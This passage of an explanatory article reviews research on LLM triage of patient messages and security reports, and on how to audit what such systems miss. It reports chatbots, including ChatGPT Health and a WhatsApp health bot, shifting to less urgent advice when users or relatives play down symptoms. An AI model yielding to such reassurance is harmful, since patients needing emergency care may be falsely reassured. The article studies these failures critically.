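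The message contains none of these numbers. To keep the example simple, suppose that the heart and breathing rates are normal and only the oxygen reading is in doubt.

| What the system does | Level it assigns | If blood oxygen is 96% | If blood oxygen is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the reading is normal | 3 | Correct | Under-triage |
| Assumes the worst | 2 | Over-triage | Correct |
| Asks for the reading | 3 or 2, depending on the answer | Correct | Correct |

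If 10 in every 100 such patients have low oxygen, assuming a normal reading under-triages those 10, while assuming the worst over-triages the other 90. Counting only these errors, it is better to assume the worst if under-triaging one patient does more than nine times as much harm as over-triaging one. But assuming the worst also puts all 100 at the same level, so the 10 who need help soonest may wait behind the other 90. NVD's worst-case policy for vaguely described software flaws has the same drawback.

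Asking avoids both errors but takes time, and the answer may not be available. A nurse can clip a sensor to the patient's finger, whereas a chatbot may only be able to ask someone at home whether they can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. Delaying a decision is also pointless if the answer can't change it. If this patient were confused, they would be level 2 whatever their oxygen reading.

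Lee and colleagues did a rough test of assuming the worst. They ran the models again with a longer prompt, which included instructions to infer severity from the context when vital signs were missing and to avoid under-triage if still unsure. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 82 urgent patients instead of 244, but it called about 198 non-urgent patients urgent instead of 33. The decrease and the increase were both about 160, so its accuracy hardly changed.

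Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, recognised fewer urgent patients with the cautious prompt than without it. The prompt also contained a worked example for each triage level, so the instruction may not have caused all of these changes. Telling a model to be cautious may not work, so a hospital that wants a cautious system needs to measure how its model triages patients.

### Whether models ask, and what they ask about

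In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, the physician Sumant Ranji points out that learning to diagnose from unstructured and incomplete information is a central part of medical training. Several recent tests have examined whether LLMs can do something similar.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated hospital staff reports. Minnesota hospitals must report 29 kinds of harmful event to the state, so someone has to decide which internal incident reports qualify. A nurse might write that a patient fell beside the bed but leave out how badly the patient was hurt, which determines whether the hospital must report the fall. The researchers generated 3,455 complete reports, modelled on real Japanese ones, and 1,362 with a deciding fact removed. Each of fifteen models could either give a verdict immediately or first question another LLM that had the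 facts.

| Model | Incomplete reports on which it asked nothing | Correct verdicts, complete reports | Correct verdicts, incomplete reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 97.8% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.6% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 88.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 99.7% | 60.3% | 38.0% |

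GPT-OSS-120B did better than Qwen3-235B on complete reports, but it seldom asked questions and did worse on incomplete ones, which is some evidence that asking helps. Llama 3.1 8B asked about most of the incomplete reports but rarely about the missing fact, so asking isn't enough on its own. The three medical models almost never asked. Han and colleagues suspect that medical training rewards confident answers given in a single reply.

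In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles from medicine and four other fields, each with a known number of missing facts. The models generally noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much, and they often stopped asking questions too soon. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. In the medical problems, which the researchers built from diagnostic guidelines, asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact.

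Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, had 11 models interview simulated emergency patients based on real hospital records. After six questions, every model had obtained about 53% of the facts the patient could have given. After ten, the models had between 58% and 68%. They did worst on medical history and medication, where even the best model obtained only 56.5% of the facts. Larger models had no clear advantage. Claude Fable 5 obtained 63.9% overall, while a version of MedGemma small enough to run on a laptop obtained 67.7%.

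Even a model that asks for more information may not choose a useful question. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), three models could diagnose a case, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of 200 situations. The researchers also compared the fact that one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, asked for with a fact picked at random from the same record. The model diagnosed correctly 43.8% of the time with the fact it asked for and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 81 cases where the two facts differed, the requested fact led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times and a worse outcome 16 times.

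Software designed to choose questions may do better. *MedClarify* (2026) found that missing information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Its agent picks questions that help distinguish between possible diagnoses, which substantially improved accuracy. Like Yang and Wu's experiment, though, the study tested diagnosis rather than triage.

### Whether the answers improve triage

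Models may make little use of facts that emerge later in a conversation. Srirag and colleagues gave six models growing portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked for an ESI level at five points. LLMs had written 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and clinicians had written the other 50. The models reached weighted kappas of 0.59 to 0.70 with the complete hospital records. They did worse with the conversations, and hardly improved after the opening exchange, in which the patient says what is wrong.

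Removing the opening of the conversation affected the models' accuracy, but removing later parts made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the patient's main complaint. The models could list the warning signs in the later answers when asked, but those signs seem not to have changed their decisions. A patient who begins with "heartburn" and mentions the stairs only when asked would be at particular risk from this anchoring.

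The researchers then let the models and three experienced clinicians choose when to commit to a triage level in 50 of the conversations. The clinicians waited for more answers and reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.94. Most of the models committed early, and the best of them reached 0.295. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between collecting facts and using them. A simple statistical classifier predicted the recorded ESI level more accurately as patients disclosed more, reaching 59% after ten questions, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level. But when the researchers gave LLMs complete conversations, the models under-triaged between 34% and 62% of patients. GLM-4.7-Flash, which had obtained the most facts when it conducted the interviews, under-triaged the most patients.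 Claude Fable 5's ratings agreed best with the recorded levels overall, but it still under-triaged 41% of patients. The Greek study found over-triage on the same scale, but it used different models and patients, and its reference labels came from doctors at one hospital.

In all these tests, the answers came from software or a prepared script, which probably makes asking questions look more effective than it would be in practice. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with an LLM in place of each participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real people using the same models. The two groups also did badly on different scenarios. A simulated patient has the answer in its instructions, while a real one may misunderstand the question, not know the answer or decide that it doesn't matter.

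## ChatGPT Health and symptoms that someone plays down

A patient's message may include someone else's opinion of the symptoms. "My husband says it's only indigestion" suggests an answer, as the word "critical" does in a bug report, but adds no medical facts. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether such remarks changed the advice of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI had launched a few days earlier.

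### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added objective data such as vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. They gave each of the 60 resulting cases to ChatGPT Health 16 times, once for every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses between 9 and 11 January 2026.

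ChatGPT Health had to write a short explanation and then choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within a few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. The prompt required it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

Three physicians independently assigned the reference labels using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.90). They gave half of the vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were edge cases. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct level.

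| Correct advice | Vignettes | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the last row, where 33 of 64 responses were C instead of D. The four vignettes in that row covered only a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

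A reviewer objected to this small number of emergencies, according to the study's peer-review file. The researchers responded by also testing stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct. Across all six conditions, it would have been right about emergencies 83% of the time, more often than about cases that could wait a day or two. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises textbook emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how an illness is developing. This is plausible, but the evidence that it misses such emergencies comes from only two illnesses, and mostly from one.

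### What objective data changed

Adding objective data raised accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the improvement came from patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health sent 95% of them to a doctor without the data and 34% with it. Advice to stay at home, like a low severity score, needs evidence that nothing worse is wrong. The researchers kept the same reference label when they removed the data, so some of the over-triage may have been reasonable caution.

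Adding data did not help ChatGPT Health recognize emergencies. It under-triaged them in 56% of responses with data and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. It never under-triaged DKA from symptoms alone, but did so in 5 of 16 responses when it also had the laboratory results. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that reassuring normal values may have misled it. They also argue that it would probably do no better with real patients, whose accounts are less complete than the vignettes. Their DKA results, in which it did better with less information, are a reason to doubt that this always holds.

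Laboratory results also affected whether a banner directing users to a crisis line appeared. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. In another scenario involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared more often with results than without, so the researchers found no consistent rule for when it appeared.

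### Danger described, waiting advised

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with clinical measurements, blood oxygen was 93–94%, and raised carbon dioxide suggested that breathing was beginning to fail. One response called the condition "unstable" and said it "needs prompt treatment", but still chose option C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several others cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), ChatGPT Health named the probable diagnosis correctly but again advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild DKA needs emergency care.

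In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy said ChatGPT Health struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". But in these responses, the tool's explanation often identified the danger, and it failed when turning that into a level of urgency.

Srirag and colleagues saw the same gap in emergency conversations. In their four open models, the typical probability assigned to the correct urgency level fell during the conversation to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value. All six models also concentrated their answers in the second and third of the five levels. A system that does this will tend to under-triage the sickest patients and over-triage those with the mildest problems, even if it interprets each symptom correctly.

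### What reassurance changed

In Ramaswamy and colleagues' edge cases, the advice differed from the answer to the unaltered vignette in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) when nobody had played the symptoms down, and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) when somebody had. The published odds ratio is 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

The 11.7 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that a change became 11.7 times as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the advice on an edge case has a 5% chance of changing without the remark, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 11.7 gives about 0.62 to 1, or a probability of 38%. The ends of the confidence interval give 16% and 66%. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of only about 4.5, because the published figure compares versions of the same case, and the advice changed much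 more easily in some cases than in others.

The effect was also less dangerous than the odds ratio suggests. Just over half of the changes (21 of 40) were towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lower of the two levels that the physicians accepted, so nearly all the downward changes still led to acceptable advice. On clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the reassuring remark did not increase under-triage. The rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, which was not a significant difference.

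Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the symptom-only asthma and DKA prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Claude recommended emergency care for DKA in all eight versions without a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with it. For asthma, the count fell from five to two. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Each version was run only once, so these counts are rough, but the drop for DKA is too large to dismiss. It shows that reassurance can outweigh strong signs of an emergency in some models.

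### What the null results can rule out

Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, 19 of ChatGPT Health's 112 responses for Black patients under-triaged them, compared with 16 of 112 for white patients. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. If a white patient had a 5% risk of under-triage, that interval would put a Black patient's risk in the same case between about 3% and 28%. The study can therefore rule out only a very large disadvantage, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't exclude a clinically important one.

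The gender comparison happened to produce the same counts, with women in place of Black patients. For barriers to care, the interval ran from 0.13 to 1.95, so a barrier might greatly reduce the odds of under-triage or nearly double them.

Repeating each vignette 16 times narrowed these ranges less than you might expect from 960 tests. A reviewer pointed out that the model isn't really tested 960 times if most of the variations leave its output unchanged. Of the 35 under-triage errors in this comparison, 33 involved asthma or DKA. ChatGPT Health got the asthma cases wrong almost regardless of who the patient was, and got most of the other cases right, so few vignettes could have revealed a difference. The same problem weakens the null result for reassurance on clear cases.

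The prompts also mentioned race only when the patient was Black, in phrases such as "Black man", so the study did not test names, dialect or other indirect cues. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three other LLMs did change the urgency of their advice with a patient's socioeconomic status, for identical symptoms. The change was protective, which the paper attributes to assumptions about access to care. It persisted when the researchers told the models to avoid bias, and it rarely showed in the models' explanations, so an audit of the explanations alone would miss an effect like this.

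### Whether the answer format caused the errors

One reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that having it choose from fixed letters made the answers comparable. They had not tried other prompts, and they listed the format as a limitation.

OpenAI welcomed the research but raised a related objection, telling Pulse that the study did not reflect typical use. It also said that it continuously updates the model. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while OpenAI worked on the service's safety.

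Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the prompt format by giving the original 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used only the version of each vignette with no reassurance or barrier. A physician checked that the prompts rewritten in a patient's voice kept the same facts and urgency.

| Prompt | Form of answer | Accuracy on all vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
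|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation and letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the same four emergency vignettes, or 25%. The 16.7% in the first row is therefore comparable with that 25%, not with the 52% that includes all 16 versions.

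The answer format clearly affects the measured rate, but here the letter format reduced under-triage instead of causing it. Many of the free-text answers were better than their scores suggest. For DKA without data, a typical answer advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the AI judges scored such advice as C. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers made the advice depend on a fact the patient had not given.

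An earlier experiment by the same team had suggested the opposite. On a different asthma case, written by an LLM, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely. The first version of the paper concluded that the answer format caused the failures, rather than the models' ability. The researchers narrowed that claim after the larger test. Because each format produces a new answer, they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how a judge scores it.

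*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on three small open models, also found effects in both directions. Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered the other two's by 10 and 7, though the 7-point drop could be chance. The researchers could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using a model's internal activity while it processed a vignette. That signal was weaker when the model chose its letter, so the format seems to interfere mainly with the choice of answer.

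The reference label for asthma is disputed too. The physician who audited the answers for the first of these two papers did not think D was the only defensible advice. If C were also acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate on the original emergencies would fall from 52% to 8%. But this is one physician's view, and three physicians who worked from guidelines disagreed. No published study appears to have retested ChatGPT Health itself with free-text answers, so it is unknown how many of its errors came from the format.

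### When patients argue with the advice

OpenAI's point about conversations has some support. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a proposed test for patient-facing triage, argues that the best reply to a vague complaint may be a well-chosen question with a brief safety warning. But a conversation also gives patients more chances to play their symptoms down.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to simulate patients who played down their symptoms to three health chatbots in use on WhatsApp. One of the chatbots coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, including during pregnancy. When a simulated patient who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, the chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. She then said that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot replied that this "can be normal".

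At first, the Kenyan chatbot maintained its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all nine, whether it ran on ChatGPT or on MedGemma. Some of the changes were to the surrounding software rather than the model's instructions. For example, the software had ended a session when the patient politely acknowledged a warning.

These results should be read with some caution. The company behind the simulation tool co-wrote the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the patients and judged the conversations, and in the early Kenyan rounds the chatbot carried over memories from one simulated patient to the next. Mittal and colleagues describe the patients' replies as adding no clinical information, but feeling a few movements is arguably a new fact, though it doesn't make waiting safe.

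The fixes were also incomplete. In a South African scenario, a child recovering from an ear infection had signs of meningitis. The revised chatbot refused seven times to say it was safe to wait until morning, but it never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

### Tests of newer models in late 2026

In two studies from the autumn of 2026, specialists scored free-text answers from newer general-purpose models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used 150 respiratory questions, 50 of which described emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 vignettes in Chinese, half of them emergencies, and ran each one three times.

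| Study and models | Emergencies tested | Scale | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues: ChatGPT Health | Asthma and DKA | Four levels, forced letter | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues: ChatGPT Health | Four textbook emergencies | Four levels, forced letter | 0% |
| Xiao and colleagues: ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 50 respiratory questions | Five levels, free text | 8%, 16% and 22% |
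| Cai and colleagues: six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 urological vignettes | Three levels, free text | 0% to 6.7% |

ChatGPT Health's own rate went from 52% to 0% when the emergencies changed, so the lower rates in the last two rows are not evidence of progress since January. The scales also differ, because Xiao and colleagues had a separate level for same-day care, while Cai and colleagues asked only whether a patient should go to the emergency department, visit a clinic or stay at home. Even within the respiratory study, only seven questions separated the best and worst models.

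Over-triage rates are also hard to compare. Over-triage occurred in 5% to 7% of the respiratory answers, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health among patients who could stay at home. But the respiratory set included routine questions about managing an illness, where a model has less reason to send anyone to a doctor.

Four of the six models that Cai and colleagues tested missed no emergencies, but some answers were dangerous even when they recommended the right level of urgency. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly told a patient with a painful, trapped foreskin to go to the emergency department, but then explained how to treat it at home, which could have delayed care.

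Claude Opus 4.8 missed the most emergencies, with 5 in 75 responses. In one case, a 58-year-old with diabetes had numbness and swelling around the groin and a slight fever, which can be early signs of a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetes and advised a clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It recommended emergency care only if the fever rose, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial. Both urologists thought this could falsely reassure the patient.

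Some of the urological vignettes included patients who played down their symptoms or relatives who suggested a harmless cause. Cai and colleagues mixed these with other misleading cues and did not report them separately, so their results can't show whether such reassurance affects the newer models' triage less.

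## How to measure which real reports a triage system misses

Researchers could count ChatGPT Health's errors because physicians had decided the right advice for each case beforehand. An organisation that triages its own reports has no such answers for the ones it closes. Someone investigates the reports it accepts and learns whether the problems are real, but investigation usually ends when it closes a report, so that report stays in the records as invalid even if the problem is real.

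In the invented example of 1,000 reports, the system accepted 42 of the 50 real ones and closed the other eight along with 891 false ones. The company would know about the 42, but if it never checked the 899 closed reports, it wouldn't know how many of those were real. As far as it could tell, its miss rate, the share of real reports that the system closes, could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the closed reports were real, to 96%, if all of them were.

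Even when the truth about every case is known, high accuracy can hide how many real reports a system misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM on 1,247 alerts from security monitoring software, recorded during a four-day attack scenario. Of these, 225 came from the attack, but the LLM could not see the labels. Even the best of five ways of organising the investigation dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Its published scores imply only one false alarm, so its accuracy was about 93%. About 92% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless, which sounds reassuring only because harmless alerts were so common.

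Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. With one approach, the LLM dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five approaches, dismissals after empty searches were right 937 times and wrong 211 times. Treating missing evidence as a sign of safety therefore looked reasonable on average, but nearly all the harm occurred in cases of real attacks.

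### Verification bias and selective labels

In medicine, this gap has been called verification bias since a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy.

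| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of people with normal scans had a biopsy. If people without a biopsy had cancer at the same rate as biopsied people with the same scan result, about 50 people with normal scans had cancer, and the scan caught only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Begg and Greenes's correction makes this adjustment.

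The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the figures go wrong when other information about the patient also affected that decision. A bug-bounty platform that learns of its mistakes through appeals has this problem, because reporters decide for themselves whether to appeal. In the 1,000-report example, the system closed four well-written real reports and four badly written ones. If three of the people who wrote well appeal successfully and none of those who wrote badly does, the records will show a miss rate of 8% for well-written reports (3 of 39) and zero for badly written ones (0 of 6), when the true rates are 10% and 40%.

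The checks on accepted and closed reports must also be equally thorough. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better than it is at recognising both sick and healthy people. A company would make this mistake if it ran the proof of concept for every accepted report but only reread a few closed ones. Such problems are common in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

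Machine learning has a related term, "selective labels", from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). Their example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person, so nobody can say whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge kept in jail. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans and knew repayment outcomes only for the applicants its loan officers had approved. The problem also affects the triage of calls to child-maltreatment hotlines. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that outcomes there are known only for the cases that staff take up.

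Selective labels matter when a company tests a new AI system on old reports. The records show who was right when the AI rejects a report that people accepted, but not when it accepts one that people closed. Using the old verdict as the reference label then counts the AI as wrong, even if the report was real.

Some researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what their triage system missed. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), a Claude agent checked failed software tests for signs of real bugs. The researchers read every candidate bug they reported but did not review the failures the agent discarded.

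### What to count

For each level of writing quality, an audit needs the miss rate among real reports, the acceptance rate among false ones, and the signed severity error.

The first two measures are most informative together. The invented system closed a larger share of the badly written reports, both real and false, so it was stricter with rough writing. If it had missed more of the badly written real reports but also accepted more of the badly written false ones, it would more likely have had trouble understanding them. Changing the threshold is the remedy for strictness, but poor understanding calls for a better reader or for asking the reporter a question.

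The signed severity error is the system's score minus the reference score, so a positive error means over-triage. Suppose a system scores every well-written report one point too high and every badly written report one point too low. If there are equal numbers of each, the average signed error is zero and the average absolute error is one point. Neither figure shows that the system over-triages well-written reports and under-triages badly written ones, so the signed error needs to be averaged separately for each group.

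### Rewriting the same report

A rewriting audit tests whether wording causes errors. It starts with reports whose truth the organisation has already established, preferably recent ones the AI cannot have seen in training. For each report, an expert lists the facts the decision depends on. Writers produce four versions, two with all the facts and two with one deciding fact missing. One version in each pair is fluent and the other is rough.

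The triage system judges each version several times, each in a new session. The repeats show how often its answer changes by chance, which Gourabathina and colleagues allowed for in their study of patient messages. The table shows what an audit of 100 real flaws might find.

| Version (invented results) | Real reports closed, of 100 |
|---|---|
| All the facts, fluent | 8 |
| All the facts, rough | 14 |
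| One fact missing, fluent | 25 |
| One fact missing, rough | 45 |

Rough writing adds 6 closures when the report is complete and 20 when a fact is missing. An audit that varied only the style of complete reports would miss most of the harm. For the incomplete versions, auditors should also record how often the system asks for the missing fact, since asking may be better than accepting or closing the report.

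The six extra closures could be due to chance. Suppose the system closed nine reports only in their rough version and three only in their fluent version. The other 88 reports got the same verdict both times, so they give no evidence about which version does worse. Twelve coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to three about 15% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Tsegai and colleagues used to compare their five approaches on the same alerts.

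A rewrite can change the facts by accident, as some of the altered patient messages showed. If "a logged-in user can crash the server" becomes "user can crash server", the rough version leaves out the fact that the attacker needs an account. To catch such changes, a second expert who hasn't seen the list of facts can write down the facts in each version. If the lists for the fluent and rough versions differ, the auditors should fix or discard the pair.

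### Deliberate defects in security reports

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) used a similar method to test LLMs that review reports rather than triage them. The reports came from security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts and write up their conclusions. The researchers introduced defects into reports that both analysts and an LLM had rated highly, producing 44 test reports.

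The researchers created four kinds of defect: conclusions without adequate reasons, claims that nobody had checked against alternatives, technical interpretations that ignored how the site used its equipment, and findings that led to no clear action. To create the first kind, they kept the conclusion and the observed facts but removed the assumptions and criteria behind the judgement. They also cut the explanations linking evidence to conclusion, replaced words such as "because" and "therefore" with vaguer ones, and stated the conclusion confidently. They kept the structure and writing style the same.

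They then checked whether the defects they had introduced mainly affected the qualities they targeted. An LLM scored the reports before and after on a five-point scale, without being told which defects had been introduced. Scores for the targeted qualities fell by 0.9 to 1.3 points on average, while scores for unrelated qualities fell by 0.1 to 0.2. An audit of a triage system could use the same check to confirm that a rewrite changed fluency but not completeness.

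| Type of review | Defect clearly identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with a checklist | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Okada and colleagues' system, with detailed guidance | 29 | 9 | 6 |

The researchers report that their system identified 86.4% of the defects, counting partial matches, and clearly identified 66%. The LLM with the simple prompt tended to approve reports that mentioned the right subjects, even when they didn't justify their conclusions. It approved one report because it described the devices and their vulnerabilities, although the report never explained what had triggered the alert.

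Okada and colleagues judged for themselves whether each comment matched a defect, and they don't report how often the system made the same criticisms of the undamaged reports. A reviewer that made every possible criticism of every report would find all the defects. A triage audit that uses only real reports has the same weakness, because a system that accepts everything never misses one, so the audit should also include rewritten false reports.

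### Rechecking closed reports at random

To find out how many real reports a triage system has missed, someone has to investigate a random sample of the reports it closed. Rewriting reports can show that wording changes the system's decisions, but not how many real reports it has missed, since that depends on what people actually send.

1. List every report that the system closed in a fixed period, including any that an earlier filter removed.
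2. Have someone who doesn't know the verdicts grade each report's writing and completeness.
3. Draw a random sample and mix in some accepted reports. Otherwise the checkers will know that the AI rejected everything they are reading.
4. Remove the AI's verdict and comments, so that the checkers can't anchor on them.
5. Investigate each report as thoroughly as an accepted one, which includes asking the reporter for missing facts.
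6. Record whether the problem is real, not real or undetermined.

Lawyers do something similar when they use software to find relevant documents for a case. They sample the documents nobody has reviewed to estimate "elusion", the share that is relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Neither HackerOne nor HackenProof has published a comparable check of the reports its AI closes.

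### Why finding no misses proves little

Suppose the company in the invented example checks 300 of its 899 closed reports and finds no real ones. If a share p of closed reports is real, the chance that n randomly chosen reports include no real ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

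When a sample of 300 closed reports contains no real ones, the limit is 1% of all closed reports, or about nine here. Nine missed reports against 42 accepted ones would be a miss rate of 18%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being a third of all closed reports, lowers the limit to seven reports, or a miss rate of 14%. The percentage limit depends mainly on the size of the sample, not on how many reports the system closed. A platform that closed 100,000 reports and found no real ones in a sample of 300 could still have missed about 1,000.

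Even when a random sample contains a few misses, the estimated miss rate varies widely from one sample to another. The true rate in the example is 16%, or eight missed reports.

| Real reports found among the 300 | Estimated number missed | Estimated miss rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 1 | 3 | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 9 | 18% | 27% |
| 4 | 12 | 22% | 17% |
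| 5 or more | 15 or more | 26% or more | 9% |

Cronin and Vickers show that a single case can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. If the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans had found no cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%. One cancer would have lowered it to 87%, and two to 77%. They also recalculated the results of a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

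### Sampling more of the badly written reports

A simple random sample of 300 closed reports has about a 20% chance of including none of the four badly written real reports that the system closed. The company would then find no misses in the group it is most worried about. It can reduce this risk by checking more reports from that group. For example, checking 225 of the 445 badly written closed reports and 75 of the 454 well-written ones lowers the chance of finding none of the four to about 6%.

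The results then need reweighting, because each report in the sample stands for a different number of closed reports. Each badly written report stands for 445/225, or about 2, and each well-written one for 454/75, or about 6. Suppose the checkers find three real reports, two badly written and one well written.

| Closed reports | Real ones found | Weight | Estimated number missed | Real ones accepted | Estimated miss rate |
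|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly written | 2 | 1.98 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Well written | 1 | 6.05 | 6 | 36 | 14% |

Weighting lowers the estimated share of missed reports that were badly written from two-thirds to 40%, while the true share in the example is 50%. When the chances of selection differ greatly, dividing by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator does, can make an estimated rate more stable. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this estimator to measure how often AI models for code fail.

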